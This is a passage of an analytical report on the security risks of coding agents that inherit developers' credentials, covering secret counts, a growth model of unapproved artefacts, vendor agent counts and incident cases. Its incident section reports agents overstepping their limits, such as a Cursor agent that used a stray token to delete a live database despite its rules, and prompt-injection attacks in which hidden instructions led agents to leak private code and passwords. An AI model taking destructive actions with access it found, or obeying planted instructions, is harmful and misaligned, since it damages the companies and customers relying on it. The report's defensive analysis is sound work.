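The closest thing to a census of secrets on developers' machines comes from an attack in November 2025, in which malicious npm packages searched infected computers for secrets. GitGuardian later analysed what the attackers had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. A valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell startup files, editor settings and the stored data of other tools. According to the company's published counts of machines by number of secrets, 44% held more than ten, although the text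 of its report gives the figure as about 30%.

These numbers are an imperfect guide to personal computers, because 59% of the machines were build servers. GitGuardian thinks the true density of credentials on developers' machines is higher, since the malware did not search the folders where agents keep their memory or the data that code editors store. The eight copies are perhaps the most useful finding for understanding an agent's reach, because an engineer who removes a key from one file has probably left it in several others.

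Agents may also leave more copies of credentials in code. Over 2025, GitGuardian found an exposed credential in 3.2% of public commits (saved changes to code) that named Claude Code as a co-author, against 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 exposed credentials per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. For much of the year its commits were also about twice as long, so each had more places where a credential could be exposed. GitGuardian adds that a person still controls what goes into a commit.

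### The objection that agents add no access

Many security specialists would agree with the title of Cosgrove's (2026) opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. The engineer in the invented example could already restart the payment service and publish packages. So could any script the engineer ran, including the installation scripts of packages written by strangers. If that is too much access, the company should reduce it, and should have done so before anyone installed an agent.

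This is mostly right about permissions, since starting an agent in a terminal does not let the account do anything new. Credentials were also leaking before coding agents existed in their present form. GitGuardian counted about 11 million leaked credentials on public GitHub in 2021.

"Inherit" is less accurate for access that the user grants directly. An engineer who could always query the database through a web page may create an API key so that an agent can query it through an MCP server. The engineer's permissions have not changed, but a configuration file now holds a long-lived key that works for anyone who copies it.

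When the access was already on the laptop, any risk the agent adds must come from how that access is used. Cosgrove also describes agents as amplifying existing risks, and they do so in three ways.

The simplest difference between an agent and a person with the same access is speed. Suppose, for illustration, that one shell command in 100,000 did serious damage. If every command that agents requested in BeyondTrust's four weeks of data had run, about 13 would have done so. A person who made mistakes at the same rate would type far fewer commands, and might notice the first error before repeating it. Ganesan also points out that agents act at machine speed, without a human checking each step.

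Untrusted text makes a larger difference, because it gives anyone whose text the agent reads a chance to use the engineer's permissions. An outsider previously had to trick the engineer or get malicious code to run on the laptop, but with prompt injection a sentence in a bug report can be enough. People fall for deceptive messages too, but an engineer will normally ignore a line in a README that asks for the contents of an SSH folder.

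Ganesan adds that agents start processes that their own safeguards don't monitor. This is a weaker reply to the objection, because a developer who builds a project by hand doesn't monitor those processes either.

Agents can also use credentials that the person has forgotten. An engineer who has forgotten a key from a project that ended two years ago will not use it, but an agent that searches the home folder for a setting will find it as easily as a new one. If a login fails, the agent may try any other credential it finds in order to finish the task. Organisations cannot count on old credentials to have expired. When GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% were still valid in January 2026. The company attributes this mainly to the difficulty of replacing a credential that many systems depend on, so the figure does not show how many people had forgotten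 theirs.

Someone who holds the objection could answer that forgotten keys are a housekeeping problem with a known fix, which is to delete them. Malware would find the keys too, so deleting them helps against both malware and agents. This is a good argument for cleaning up laptops, whatever one thinks of agents.

An access review might find that the engineer's job justifies every credential in the invented example, because the engineer uses them every week to publish packages and restart services. But the agent has been asked to do only one task. For the few minutes that takes, it doesn't need permission to restart the payment service, though it could still use that permission if something goes wrong.

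## How agents multiply across an organisation

A single laptop can hold several agents, each with its own tools attached. *IDE & AI Agents*, documentation from the security company StepSecurity, divides a developer's setup into layers: coding tools, their extensions, agent plugins, MCP servers and skills (instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job). Developers install each layer separately, and each updates on its own schedule. A company can therefore acquire a new agent, or a new ability for an existing one, without anyone treating it as a decision.

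### How a new agent reaches a laptop

Many companies withhold administrator rights from ordinary employees, so only the IT department can change a laptop's system folders. Employees can still install programs in their own home folders, where many command-line agents can run. Developers can install other agents through package managers, the tools they already use to download code for other work. Canale and Soulis list npm packages among the signs of Claude Code and Codex, and Python packages among the signs of Aider and Open Interpreter. A home-made agent needs only a script and a program to run it, and most developers already have such a program.

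An update can also add an agent to software that employees already use. GitHub Copilot began by suggesting code as the programmer typed and now has an agent mode. Claude Desktop began as a chat window and now has an agent feature called Cowork. A company that approved either product before it had these features may still have an accurate list of approved software, but the product can now act in ways that nobody considered when approving it.

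Editor extensions are even easier to install, since a developer can add one from a menu in an editor the company already allows. The extension then runs inside the editor's process. Canale and Soulis name about a dozen such products, including Cline, Continue, Amazon Q and Gemini Code Assist. Some send requests to the vendor's servers, while others use whichever model service the user has configured. Two people with the same extension may therefore be sending company code to different firms, and the company may not have a contract with either.

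Desktop agents extend agent use to employees who do not program. According to BizTech Magazine's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), companies encourage employees to build and deploy their own agents and then don't always know which agents they have. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that fear of layoffs is also pushing staff at every level, including executives, to take crash courses in programming and build AI applications without IT's knowledge.

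Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of survey respondents use agents at work, up from 31% in the company's 2025 survey. Forty percent of developers use them daily, as do 52% of architects, who design software systems. The two surveys may have reached different mixes of people, but that alone can't easily explain a near doubling in about a year. Both surveys also include agents that run in the cloud.

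### Project files, plugins and skills

The project file that lets a team share MCP servers is named `.mcp.json` in Claude Code. A server spreads through it like this:

1. An engineer adds a server to `.mcp.json` and saves the change to the team's repository.
2. Everyone who copies the repository, or updates an existing copy, receives the file with the rest of the code.
3. A colleague starts an interactive Claude Code session in the folder. If the colleague has not trusted that folder before, Claude Code first asks whether to trust it.
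4. Claude Code separately asks the colleague to approve the servers in the file.
5. If the colleague agrees, Claude Code can start a local server from the file, and that server runs under the colleague's account.

The approval step is a real obstacle to a stranger's server, but Anthropic notes that some sessions skip it. The step also leaves the decision to each user. A new employee who sees the prompt in the team's main project has little reason to refuse, and may assume that somebody has already checked the server. That may be true if colleagues reviewed the change in step 1. In a project downloaded from the internet, the file's author may be unknown to everyone at the company.

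Other editors and agents read similar files, such as `.vscode/mcp.json` in VS Code. A security team that checked all of these files would still miss some servers, because users can also connect servers in their own settings or through their Claude accounts, and plugins can add them too.

A plugin is a bundle of additions to an agent. Columbus describes a staged demonstration by CrowdStrike, an endpoint security company, in which Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin registered a local MCP server that tried to steal credentials each time the agent used a tool. The single installation put both the plugin and the server on the laptop, and a user who checked only the plugin's description could have missed the server.

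Skills spread even more easily because they are mostly text. An employee can copy one from a public collection, edit it and send it to colleagues in a chat message. Snyk sells tools for securing code, and its *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found at least one skill on the machines of 22.8% of developers at a group of large companies that were helping to design Snyk's product. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) reports an average of 18 skills per developer and a maximum of 135 on one machine. The average probably covers only developers who have skills, since an average of 18 across all developers would mean about 79 for each one who has any.

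Copying a skill also copies its faults. Snyk examined 3,984 skills from two public collections and found a critical security problem in 13.4% of them. In another staged CrowdStrike demonstration, a search found 12 agents that had used the same malicious skill.

### Parallel sessions, scheduled sessions and artefacts

One installed agent can run many times at once. An engineer can open four terminals and start a session in each, and some agents can start subagents to handle parts of a task. These all share one installation and one person's credentials, so they increase the work agents do on a laptop without adding entries to its software inventory. Stack Overflow found that 85% of people who work with several specialised agents use them daily, compared with 54% of people who use a single agent.

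A session can also start when nobody is at the keyboard, because Windows, macOS and Linux all have schedulers that can start an agent at a set time. Nobody can answer permission prompts during an overnight run, so the engineer has to grant the permissions in advance. The job then runs every night until someone removes it, even if the engineer has stopped reading its output.

Canale and Soulis sort the growth of unapproved tools into three orders. An agent that an employee installs is a first-order tool. Suppose the employee asks it for a weekly sales summary, and the agent writes a script, schedules it and sets up an MCP server for the sales database. The script, the scheduled job and the server are all second-order artefacts. If the script calls a language model and can run commands, it may later write a second script to handle a change in the data, without anyone asking for it. That second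 script is a third-order artefact.

Older shadow IT consisted mostly of tools that employees acquired but someone else had built. Canale and Soulis argue that agents have made it almost free to build a small tool that is good enough for one person. They cite trade-press coverage of a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because staff could build it themselves with coding agents.

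Studies of whether AI speeds up programmers give mixed results. Joel Becker and colleagues found in a randomised trial that early-2025 tools made experienced developers 19% slower on mature code. In an earlier experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues found a 55.8% speed-up on a single well-defined task. A sales summary for one's own use is much closer to the well-defined task, so the mixed results matter less here.

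There is also evidence that people increasingly use agents to change things, not only to look them up. Merlin Stein's analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which Canale and Soulis cite, found that the share of use going to tools that take action rose from 27% to 65% in little more than a year. This makes second-order artefacts more likely, but it does not show that artefacts create other artefacts, which is the most important assumption in Canale and Soulis's mathematical model.

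### The compounding model

Canale and Soulis first describe shadow IT without agents. Each month, every employee who uses unapproved tools acquires κ (kappa) new ones on average, and a share δ (delta) of the existing tools disappears. If all N employees take part, the number of tools rises until monthly losses equal monthly additions, at κN/δ. The total therefore grows with the number of employees, but the number of tools per employee levels off at κ/δ.

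With agents, the number of unapproved artefacts in the next month is:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| t | The month | |
| X(t) | Unapproved artefacts that exist in month t | |
| A(t) | Employees who use an unapproved agent in month t | Rises towards all N employees |
| ρ (rho) | New artefacts that each of those employees creates per month, through an agent | 0.5 |
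| δ (delta) | Share of artefacts that disappear each month, because the company retires them or people abandon them | 0.05, then 0.15 |
| φ (phi) | Share of artefacts that are themselves agentic | σφ = 0.10, which follows from the other values |
| σ (sigma) | New artefacts that each agentic artefact creates per month without a person | |

Each month, a share δ of existing artefacts disappears. A share φ is agentic, and each of those creates σ new artefacts a month, which adds σφX(t) to the stock. People add another ρA(t) through their agents. The product σφ would be 0.10 if, for example, one artefact in five were agentic and each of those created a new artefact every two months.

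The expression in brackets is the monthly growth factor, g = 1 − δ + σφ. If σφ is smaller than δ, g is below 1 and the stock settles at ρN/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger than δ, g is above 1 and the stock grows exponentially. Hiring fewer people, or even persuading every employee to give up agents, would not then stop the growth, because existing artefacts would produce new ones faster than old ones disappeared.

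Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, all already using an unapproved agent, and no artefacts yet. (In the paper's own illustration, adoption rises gradually to about 70% after a year.) With ρ = 0.5, employees create 500 artefacts a month. The two cases differ only in the share of artefacts that disappears each month.

| Artefacts after | Below the threshold: δ = 0.15, σφ = 0.10, g = 0.95 | Above the threshold: δ = 0.05, σφ = 0.10, g = 1.05 |
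|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 975 | 1,025 |
| 1 year | 4,600 | 8,000 |
| 2 years | 7,100 | 22,300 |
| 5 years | 9,500 | 176,800 |

Below the threshold, the stock approaches 0.5 × 1,000 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10,000, or ten artefacts per employee. Above it, the existing stock grows by 5% a month even if people add nothing, enough to double it in about 14 months. By the end of the fifth year, people still create 500 artefacts a month, while other artefacts create more than 17,000.

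Even in the bounded case, the stock reaches ten artefacts per employee, which is ten times the level that Canale and Soulis give for shadow IT without agents. Removing artefacts faster therefore does not restore that earlier level. A company can also be in trouble without crossing the threshold. If δ is 0.05 and σφ is 0.04, the stock stops growing only when it reaches 50 artefacts per employee.

δ and σφ affect where the stock settles only through the gap between them. A company that removes 15% of its artefacts each month while they reproduce at 10% ends up with the same stock as if it removed 5% and they did not reproduce. This is the reason to control automations that can create other automations, even if they are a small part of the whole. A company can also offer approved alternatives, which reduces A, or restrict what agents may install, which reduces ρ and σ.

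Canale and Soulis present this as an argument rather than a forecast. The model is linear, so growth is exponential whenever g exceeds 1. A real company would run into limits that the equation leaves out, such as its computing budget, its employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating. The five-year figure of 177 artefacts per employee reflects those missing limits. Canale and Soulis use illustrative parameter values and do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ, and without one nobody can say whether artefacts reproduce at a rate that matters.

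In the table, the two companies differ by only 50 artefacts after two months, and both totals are rising quickly. A security team that saw its count double could not tell from the total whether the company was above the threshold or more employees had started using agents. It would need to know which artefacts people had requested and which had come from other artefacts.

Another problem is that A(t) counts only employees who use an unapproved agent. If a company approved Claude Code for everyone, A(t) would fall, and so would the predicted number of new artefacts. But the same employees would probably keep asking for the same scripts and scheduled jobs, and the company would know no more about those than before. The model also gives every artefact equal weight, so a forgotten script that renames photographs counts as much as an MCP server with a database password.

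### Counts of agents inside companies

CrowdStrike reported that a Fortune 500 company found 18,000 AI agents on its endpoints in August 2026, on the first day it used the discovery feature in CrowdStrike's software. The company had approved 300. The agents found included the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, used the case in September to introduce Falcon Guardian, the product that includes the discovery feature.

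These figures come from one customer, which CrowdStrike chose for the opening slide of a product launch. CrowdStrike has not named the company, so readers cannot compare the 18,000 agents with its number of employees. The comparison with 300 also depends on what was counted. If the company had approved 300 products or projects, one approval could cover thousands of installed copies. CrowdStrike (2026) says its inventory lists both dormant and running agents, although Columbus describes the 18,000 as active.

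At an investor briefing, CrowdStrike also put the number of agents at roughly 90 per employee. It attributed the figure to outside research that it did not identify, so readers cannot check what the researchers counted or where. The figure is hard to reconcile with the Fortune 500 case, because at 90 agents each, 18,000 agents would belong to just 200 employees, an implausibly small workforce for a company of that size. Either that company is far below the average or the two figures count different things. Until the source is public, the figure of 90 is of little use for estimating how many agents are on laptops.

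CrowdStrike has a direct financial interest in a high ratio of agents to employees. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told investors in August that recurring revenue from its AI security product had nearly tripled in a quarter. According to Webull, an investment platform, he predicted that this business would eventually outgrow the company's main one as that ratio rises. Kurtz also said on the call, according to Stock Alarm's transcript, that use of custom agents on endpoints had grown by more than 100% "in recent months" across a sample of customers. He gave no starting number, so the absolute increase may be small.

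The figures with the largest known sample come from Snyk and cover nearly 10,000 developer environments. Canale and Soulis cite them as "industry measurements". Snyk reported in June 2026 that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server, 43% ran two or more AI coding tools, and 37% ran three or more. Only 6% therefore ran exactly two, so most developers who ran more than one tool ran at least three.

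Snyk counted 4,524 different server configurations among the roughly 5,000 developers who had any server. Some of the differences may be trivial, such as the same server with access to a different folder. Even so, a security team reviewing each configuration could not expect a short list to cover most of its engineers. A few developers ran a disproportionate share of the servers, with the top 1% of those who had any running 13 or more at once.

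Snyk collected this data from machines that its own software had scanned, including those of early customers for its agent-security product. Such companies may have more agents than average, since they were worried enough to look, or they may be more careful. Snyk also has a commercial interest in the findings. An executive quoted in the product's launch announcement says that most organisations have no complete inventory of their agents, MCP servers and skills, and that the product closes this gap. That interest does not make the measurements wrong, and they are more informative than CrowdStrike's single case because they give shares of a known number of developers.

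Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption Volume II* (2026) reports a slower rise in a different measure, the share of organisations running agentic software, which went from 28% to 33% in six months. This measure covers software that companies build, and an organisation with one agent counts the same as one with a thousand, so the share could rise slowly while the number of agents on laptops grew much faster.

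Some evidence of wide adoption comes from sources that don't sell security products, including Stack Overflow's surveys and a study by Romain Robbes and colleagues, cited by Canale and Soulis. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects already use coding agents. Neither source includes a count of the agents or artefacts inside a company, but together they make it likely that the security companies are right about the direction of growth, whatever the true numbers are.

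### What "unapproved" means in these counts

An unapproved agent is one that the organisation has not reviewed and accepted. The organisation may never have forbidden it, and may not even have a review process. CrowdStrike would not tell VentureBeat how many of the remaining 17,700 agents in the Fortune 500 case were shadow AI. Kurtz has used the term "shadow AI" more loosely. In his keynote, as BizTech Magazine quotes it, he described a customer's "entire AI agent fleet" as "known as shadow AI", which would include agents the customer had approved.

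Snyk's figures do not separate approved servers from unapproved ones either, so the 50.8% covers all use, whether or not it broke company rules. Among developers with MCP servers, one in seven had at least one security finding, and one in twelve had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. Snyk's scanner detected none for the rest, but a clean scan does not establish that a server needs all the access it has.

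Canale and Soulis expect most unapproved agents, like older shadow IT, to belong to well-intentioned employees, who often don't know a policy exists. Their detection tool shows the employee a notice about the policy but does not block the agent. They argue that blocking agents before a company can see them only pushes people towards less visible channels, and that decisions to block belong to other controls.

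## How inherited access has led to damage

Approving an agent does not limit the damage it can do. In one of the best-documented accidents of 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, even though the company had chosen the agent, paid for a leading model and written safety rules for it. The damage on record has four main causes. Agents have made mistakes, as in this case, and have followed instructions that outsiders planted in text. Malicious software has stolen the credentials that agents use, and at least one employee has allegedly used an agent to take company code.

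### Agent error

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database that held those bookings. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
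2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. To do this it needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live database.

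The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own project rules, but Crane points out that such rules are text the model is supposed to follow, and nothing enforces them. Crane also says that every Railway token had full power over the account's systems, and that there was no on-screen warning of this when the token was created.

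Railway disputes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that the company already offered, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest option. He concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS had its data back, so the lasting loss was much smaller than Crane feared when he wrote the post. Railway now delays deletions requested through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions from its dashboard. Railway (2026) told customers that it made the change after an agent used a token "it found on a developer's machine".

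When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an answer afterwards from the text of the conversation. The answer may not match whatever produced the command.

A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. A token for managing the live site's domains might not have, because none of the three narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited to one kind of action. Anyone able to change a live domain with such a token could perhaps also have deleted the live environment's storage. The 48-hour delay would have limited the harm whichever token was used.

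Amazon's case is smaller, and the parties disagree about whether AI played any part in it. In December 2025 Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times later cited people familiar with the matter who said Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and described two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted by The Stack.

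Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The failure affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the report of a second event affecting its cloud business entirely false. According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so there may have been an incident that customers did not see. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

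The two accounts are compatible. An over-broad role made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen a step that the engineer would not have taken. In its published statement, Amazon does not address who or what chose to delete the environment. By its account, narrower access would have prevented the outage. The company also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests it did not think correcting one role was enough.

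Later retellings have added details that are hard to verify. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, says the outage lasted thirteen hours. It quotes the engineer's request to Kiro without saying where the wording comes from, and lists the alternatives Kiro supposedly considered. It is also unclear from public accounts whether Kiro was running on a laptop, though it was using an engineer's role.

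More deletions were reported in the autumn of 2026, on thinner evidence. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code wiped the files from a developer's machine. If true, the agent needed no credential beyond the developer's login, and only a limit on which files it could change would have helped. In Sweden, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system also failed, but the raw footage survived. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, much as Amazon had. Nobody has established that this agent ran on an employee's computer.

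Agents have also exposed information without deleting anything. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all of the PC's environment variables, including live passwords. The article also reports leaks of production passwords and HR tokens after an assistant read entire configuration files in ten sessions. The repetition is the more worrying detail, since a person who had been warned would probably remember the next day. The data comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, and exposure does not mean that anyone misused the passwords. The harm depends on whether the laptop holds live passwords or only test ones, who can read the conversation, and how soon the company replaces the exposed passwords.

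In a larger exposure, reported by Corvin (2026) in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 firms in public repositories, an average of about 38 per firm. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. Coding agents often take screenshots to check a page they have just changed, so the access that produced these images may have been ordinary. A credential that covered only private repositories would have kept the agents from publishing them.

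### Injected instructions

The usual example of prompt injection against an employee's access involves GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent work with code and bug reports on GitHub. In Ganesan's summary, someone filed a malicious issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, and an agent that read it copied material from private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's single token covered every repository the user could open.

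Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs staged this as a demonstration in 2025, and no company lost code, although Ganesan lists it among documented incidents. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped it, because the agent could not have read anything private. An engineer whose task involves both repositories would still be exposed, because the agent would need permission to read one and write to the other.

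In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported a similar test of GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI. The technology adviser Heaton (2026) describes it in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, a summary of the month's incidents. The researchers ran the agent in a mode that does not ask for approval and told it to read one web page, which contained hidden instructions. Twenty-eight seconds later, the contents of a file of production passwords reached a server the researchers controlled. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the computer.

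The result depended heavily on the model. One model followed the hidden instructions in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Users who let Copilot CLI choose a model automatically cannot see which one it chose, so two engineers with the same settings may face quite different risks.

GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, saying the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That was true of the test, but avoiding untrusted content is hard in everyday work. Developers routinely have agents read documentation, bug reports and other people's code, and they can't inspect every page first.

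This attack needed only permission to read a local file and an internet connection, so a narrower GitHub token would have made no difference. Keeping production passwords off the laptop would have left nothing valuable in the file. An approval prompt before data was sent out might also have worked, if the user had read it.

The three attacks in "Comment and Control", which took secrets from agents on GitHub's build servers, were also tests by researchers. These cases show that injected instructions can make an agent use an employee's access against the employer. They are much weaker evidence of how often criminals attack agents on laptops this way.

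### Malicious software on the developer's machine

Criminals have stolen credentials from developers' computers on a large scale, mostly with ordinary malware. In the "s1ngularity" attack of August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. Ganesan reports that the malware stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, and that it used AI command-line tools already installed on them to search for secrets.

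The agents were useful to the attackers but probably not essential. Any program running under the developer's account could have read the same files, and malware can search a fixed list of locations without an agent. Limiting what the agent could read would have blocked one method of searching, but removing long-lived keys from the disk would have reduced the theft whichever method the malware used.

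Shai-Hulud is a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself) that appeared in September 2025. It steals npm and GitHub tokens and uses them to publish infected versions of packages that the victim maintains, which other developers then install. The November 2025 theft that GitGuardian analysed used a later version of the worm.

Ganesan attributes the worm's spread to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. A developer without such a token on the laptop could still have lost other secrets, but the worm could not have spread through that developer's packages. Narrower access would therefore have protected other companies more than the first victim.

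The worm's creators and imitators have kept extending it. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Aikido found a variant in more than 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. By September Shai-Hulud was searching 469 locations for credentials, including the configuration files of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). Agents have added to the credentials it can steal, because each service they connect to may leave another token in a file.

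On 8 October 2026 attackers put a version of the worm into tensorlake, another npm package. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) identifies the infected release as 0.5.144. Cross's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (2026) reports that the worm targeted Claude configuration files, Amazon cloud credentials and server cluster secrets. Cross adds that it also installs a monitor that deletes the user's entire home folder if someone revokes the stolen GitHub tokens. Companies normally revoke stolen credentials before cleaning the computer. Here they would have to remove the monitor or disconnect the computer before revoking the tokens, which the attackers could keep using in the meantime.

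Other attackers have used coding agents to restart their malware. Settings in a repository can make an agent run a command when a session begins, and they spread to colleagues as a shared `.mcp.json` file does. Heaton cites Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that a worm in more than 400 npm packages installs itself this way. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) reports a smaller outbreak that compromised 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners and could start through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code.

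Google has attributed a more targeted use of the same idea to a suspected North Korean group. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, the group used deception to get into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, then reached their internal code. There it changed Claude Code's configuration files so that the agent downloaded a backdoor, a hidden means of entry. The group already had access before it tampered with the agent, so giving the agent narrower credentials would not have kept it out. Restricting who could change the shared settings, or reviewing those changes as code, might have stopped the backdoor from spreading.

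On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) summarises Cursor's published account of its investigation. The intruders began with a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. They obtained data from one of Cursor's internal systems, found another credential in that data, and used it to place the malicious copies where the marketplace would serve them.

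Up to 5,000 developers were exposed to an attempted backdoor, though the attackers may have entered far fewer computers. An employee could have followed every company rule, installed an approved agent from the usual place and still received the malicious version. Keeping fewer credentials on the laptop would have limited what a backdoor could reach, but would not have prevented the infection. The better opportunity to prevent it was inside Cursor, where one stolen key led to a credential that could change what thousands of customers installed.

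### Deliberate misuse by an employee

Float Technologies, a four-person start-up in Copenhagen, says that its former chief technology officer used Claude Code to copy its entire codebase into his private accounts and then asked the agent to erase the evidence. *Claude Code Helped a Startup's Ex-CTO Copy Its Entire Codebase* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation that reconstructed the events from about 3 GB of chat logs left on his work laptop. In January 2026 he asked Claude to make a remote backup of all the data on the laptop. Float confirmed the outline of the events in a statement on 3 December.

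The account is the company's allegation against a former executive, although the logs are unusually detailed evidence. Narrower access would have been hard to arrange, because a chief technology officer in a company of four could reasonably need all the code. An agent making a legitimate backup would also use much the same commands. A rule against copying company code to personal accounts, enforced by something other than the agent, would have addressed the problem more directly. The executive could have copied the code without an agent, so the case is weak evidence that agents cause insider theft, though it does suggest that they can make it easier.

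### Incident counts and surveys

All of these cases became public because somebody chose to disclose them. Crane wrote a post while his customers were still in trouble, and insiders told a newspaper about Kiro. Security companies announce attacks partly because they sell protection against them. An agent that deletes a test database, or one whose owner quietly restores a backup, is much less likely to appear in the news, and sessions that end without harm are not reported at all.

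The largest collection is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, a company that sells data security software. Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It accepted about 5% of them (344) as verified cases in which agents caused damage that mattered to companies, and found no outside attacker in 188 of those cases.

The 188 cases show that accidents with agents do happen, but they cannot be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many sessions took place over the same period. For scale, the agents of BeyondTrust's customers alone requested about 1.28 million shell commands in four weeks. The true number of accidents is surely higher than 188, since companies have little reason to publicise their own, but harmless sessions outnumber accidents by an unknown and probably enormous factor.

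Cyera's categories also don't show how many accidents narrower access would have prevented. NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about managing the credentials of software, reports that Cyera put 59 incidents under poor access control, bypassed guardrails and privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than intended), and 137 under real-world damage. The two groups total 196, so they either overlap or include cases with an attacker. The group of 59 also mixes agents that had too much access from the start with agents that got around a limit, and these two problems need different fixes.

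Public databases of incidents can preserve early mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and labels its summaries as AI-generated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. That figure appears to be how long Crane had waited for news of a recovery when he wrote his post. By then PocketOS's customers were working again from the old backup. Railway later recovered the missing data, so a researcher who counted this well-known case as a permanent loss would be wrong.

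Surveys produce far larger figures, such as a claim that 47% of enterprises have had an "AI agent incident". Depending on the questionnaire, an incident could be a deleted database, a wrong answer to a customer or a risky command that a control blocked. Some respondents may also count a chatbot as an agent. Companies that sell agent security often sponsor these surveys, and they benefit from the higher number that a broad definition produces. Surveys can also undercount incidents, because a manager who does not know which agents employees have installed cannot report what those agents did. Even an accurate 47% would be the share of companies with at least one incident, which is much more likely at a company with 10,000 agents than at one with ten.

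## What counts as one agent, and which tools can see it

How many agents a company has depends partly on what it counts as one. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, security software that many companies run on their laptops, can list the agents it finds there. It counts each combination of agent type, user and device as one agent. If one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender shows one entry. Using Claude Code on a second laptop would add another.

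Other units are equally reasonable and give very different totals. Suppose that a team has ten engineers with one laptop each. The team and its figures are invented:

- All ten engineers have Claude Code. Four of them have two copies, because they installed it through npm and later again with a different installer.
- Six engineers also have Cursor.
- At three in the afternoon, eight engineers have Claude Code open. Five have one session each and three have four each, and every session is a separate process.
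- Cursor is open on four laptops. On each, it runs as six processes with one agent session.
- Two of the Claude Code sessions have started five subagents each.
- Every engineer has connected three MCP servers to Claude Code, and every Cursor user has connected two to Cursor. All of them run on the laptop, and each session starts its own copies.

| What counts as one agent | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
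| A product | Claude Code and Cursor | 2 |
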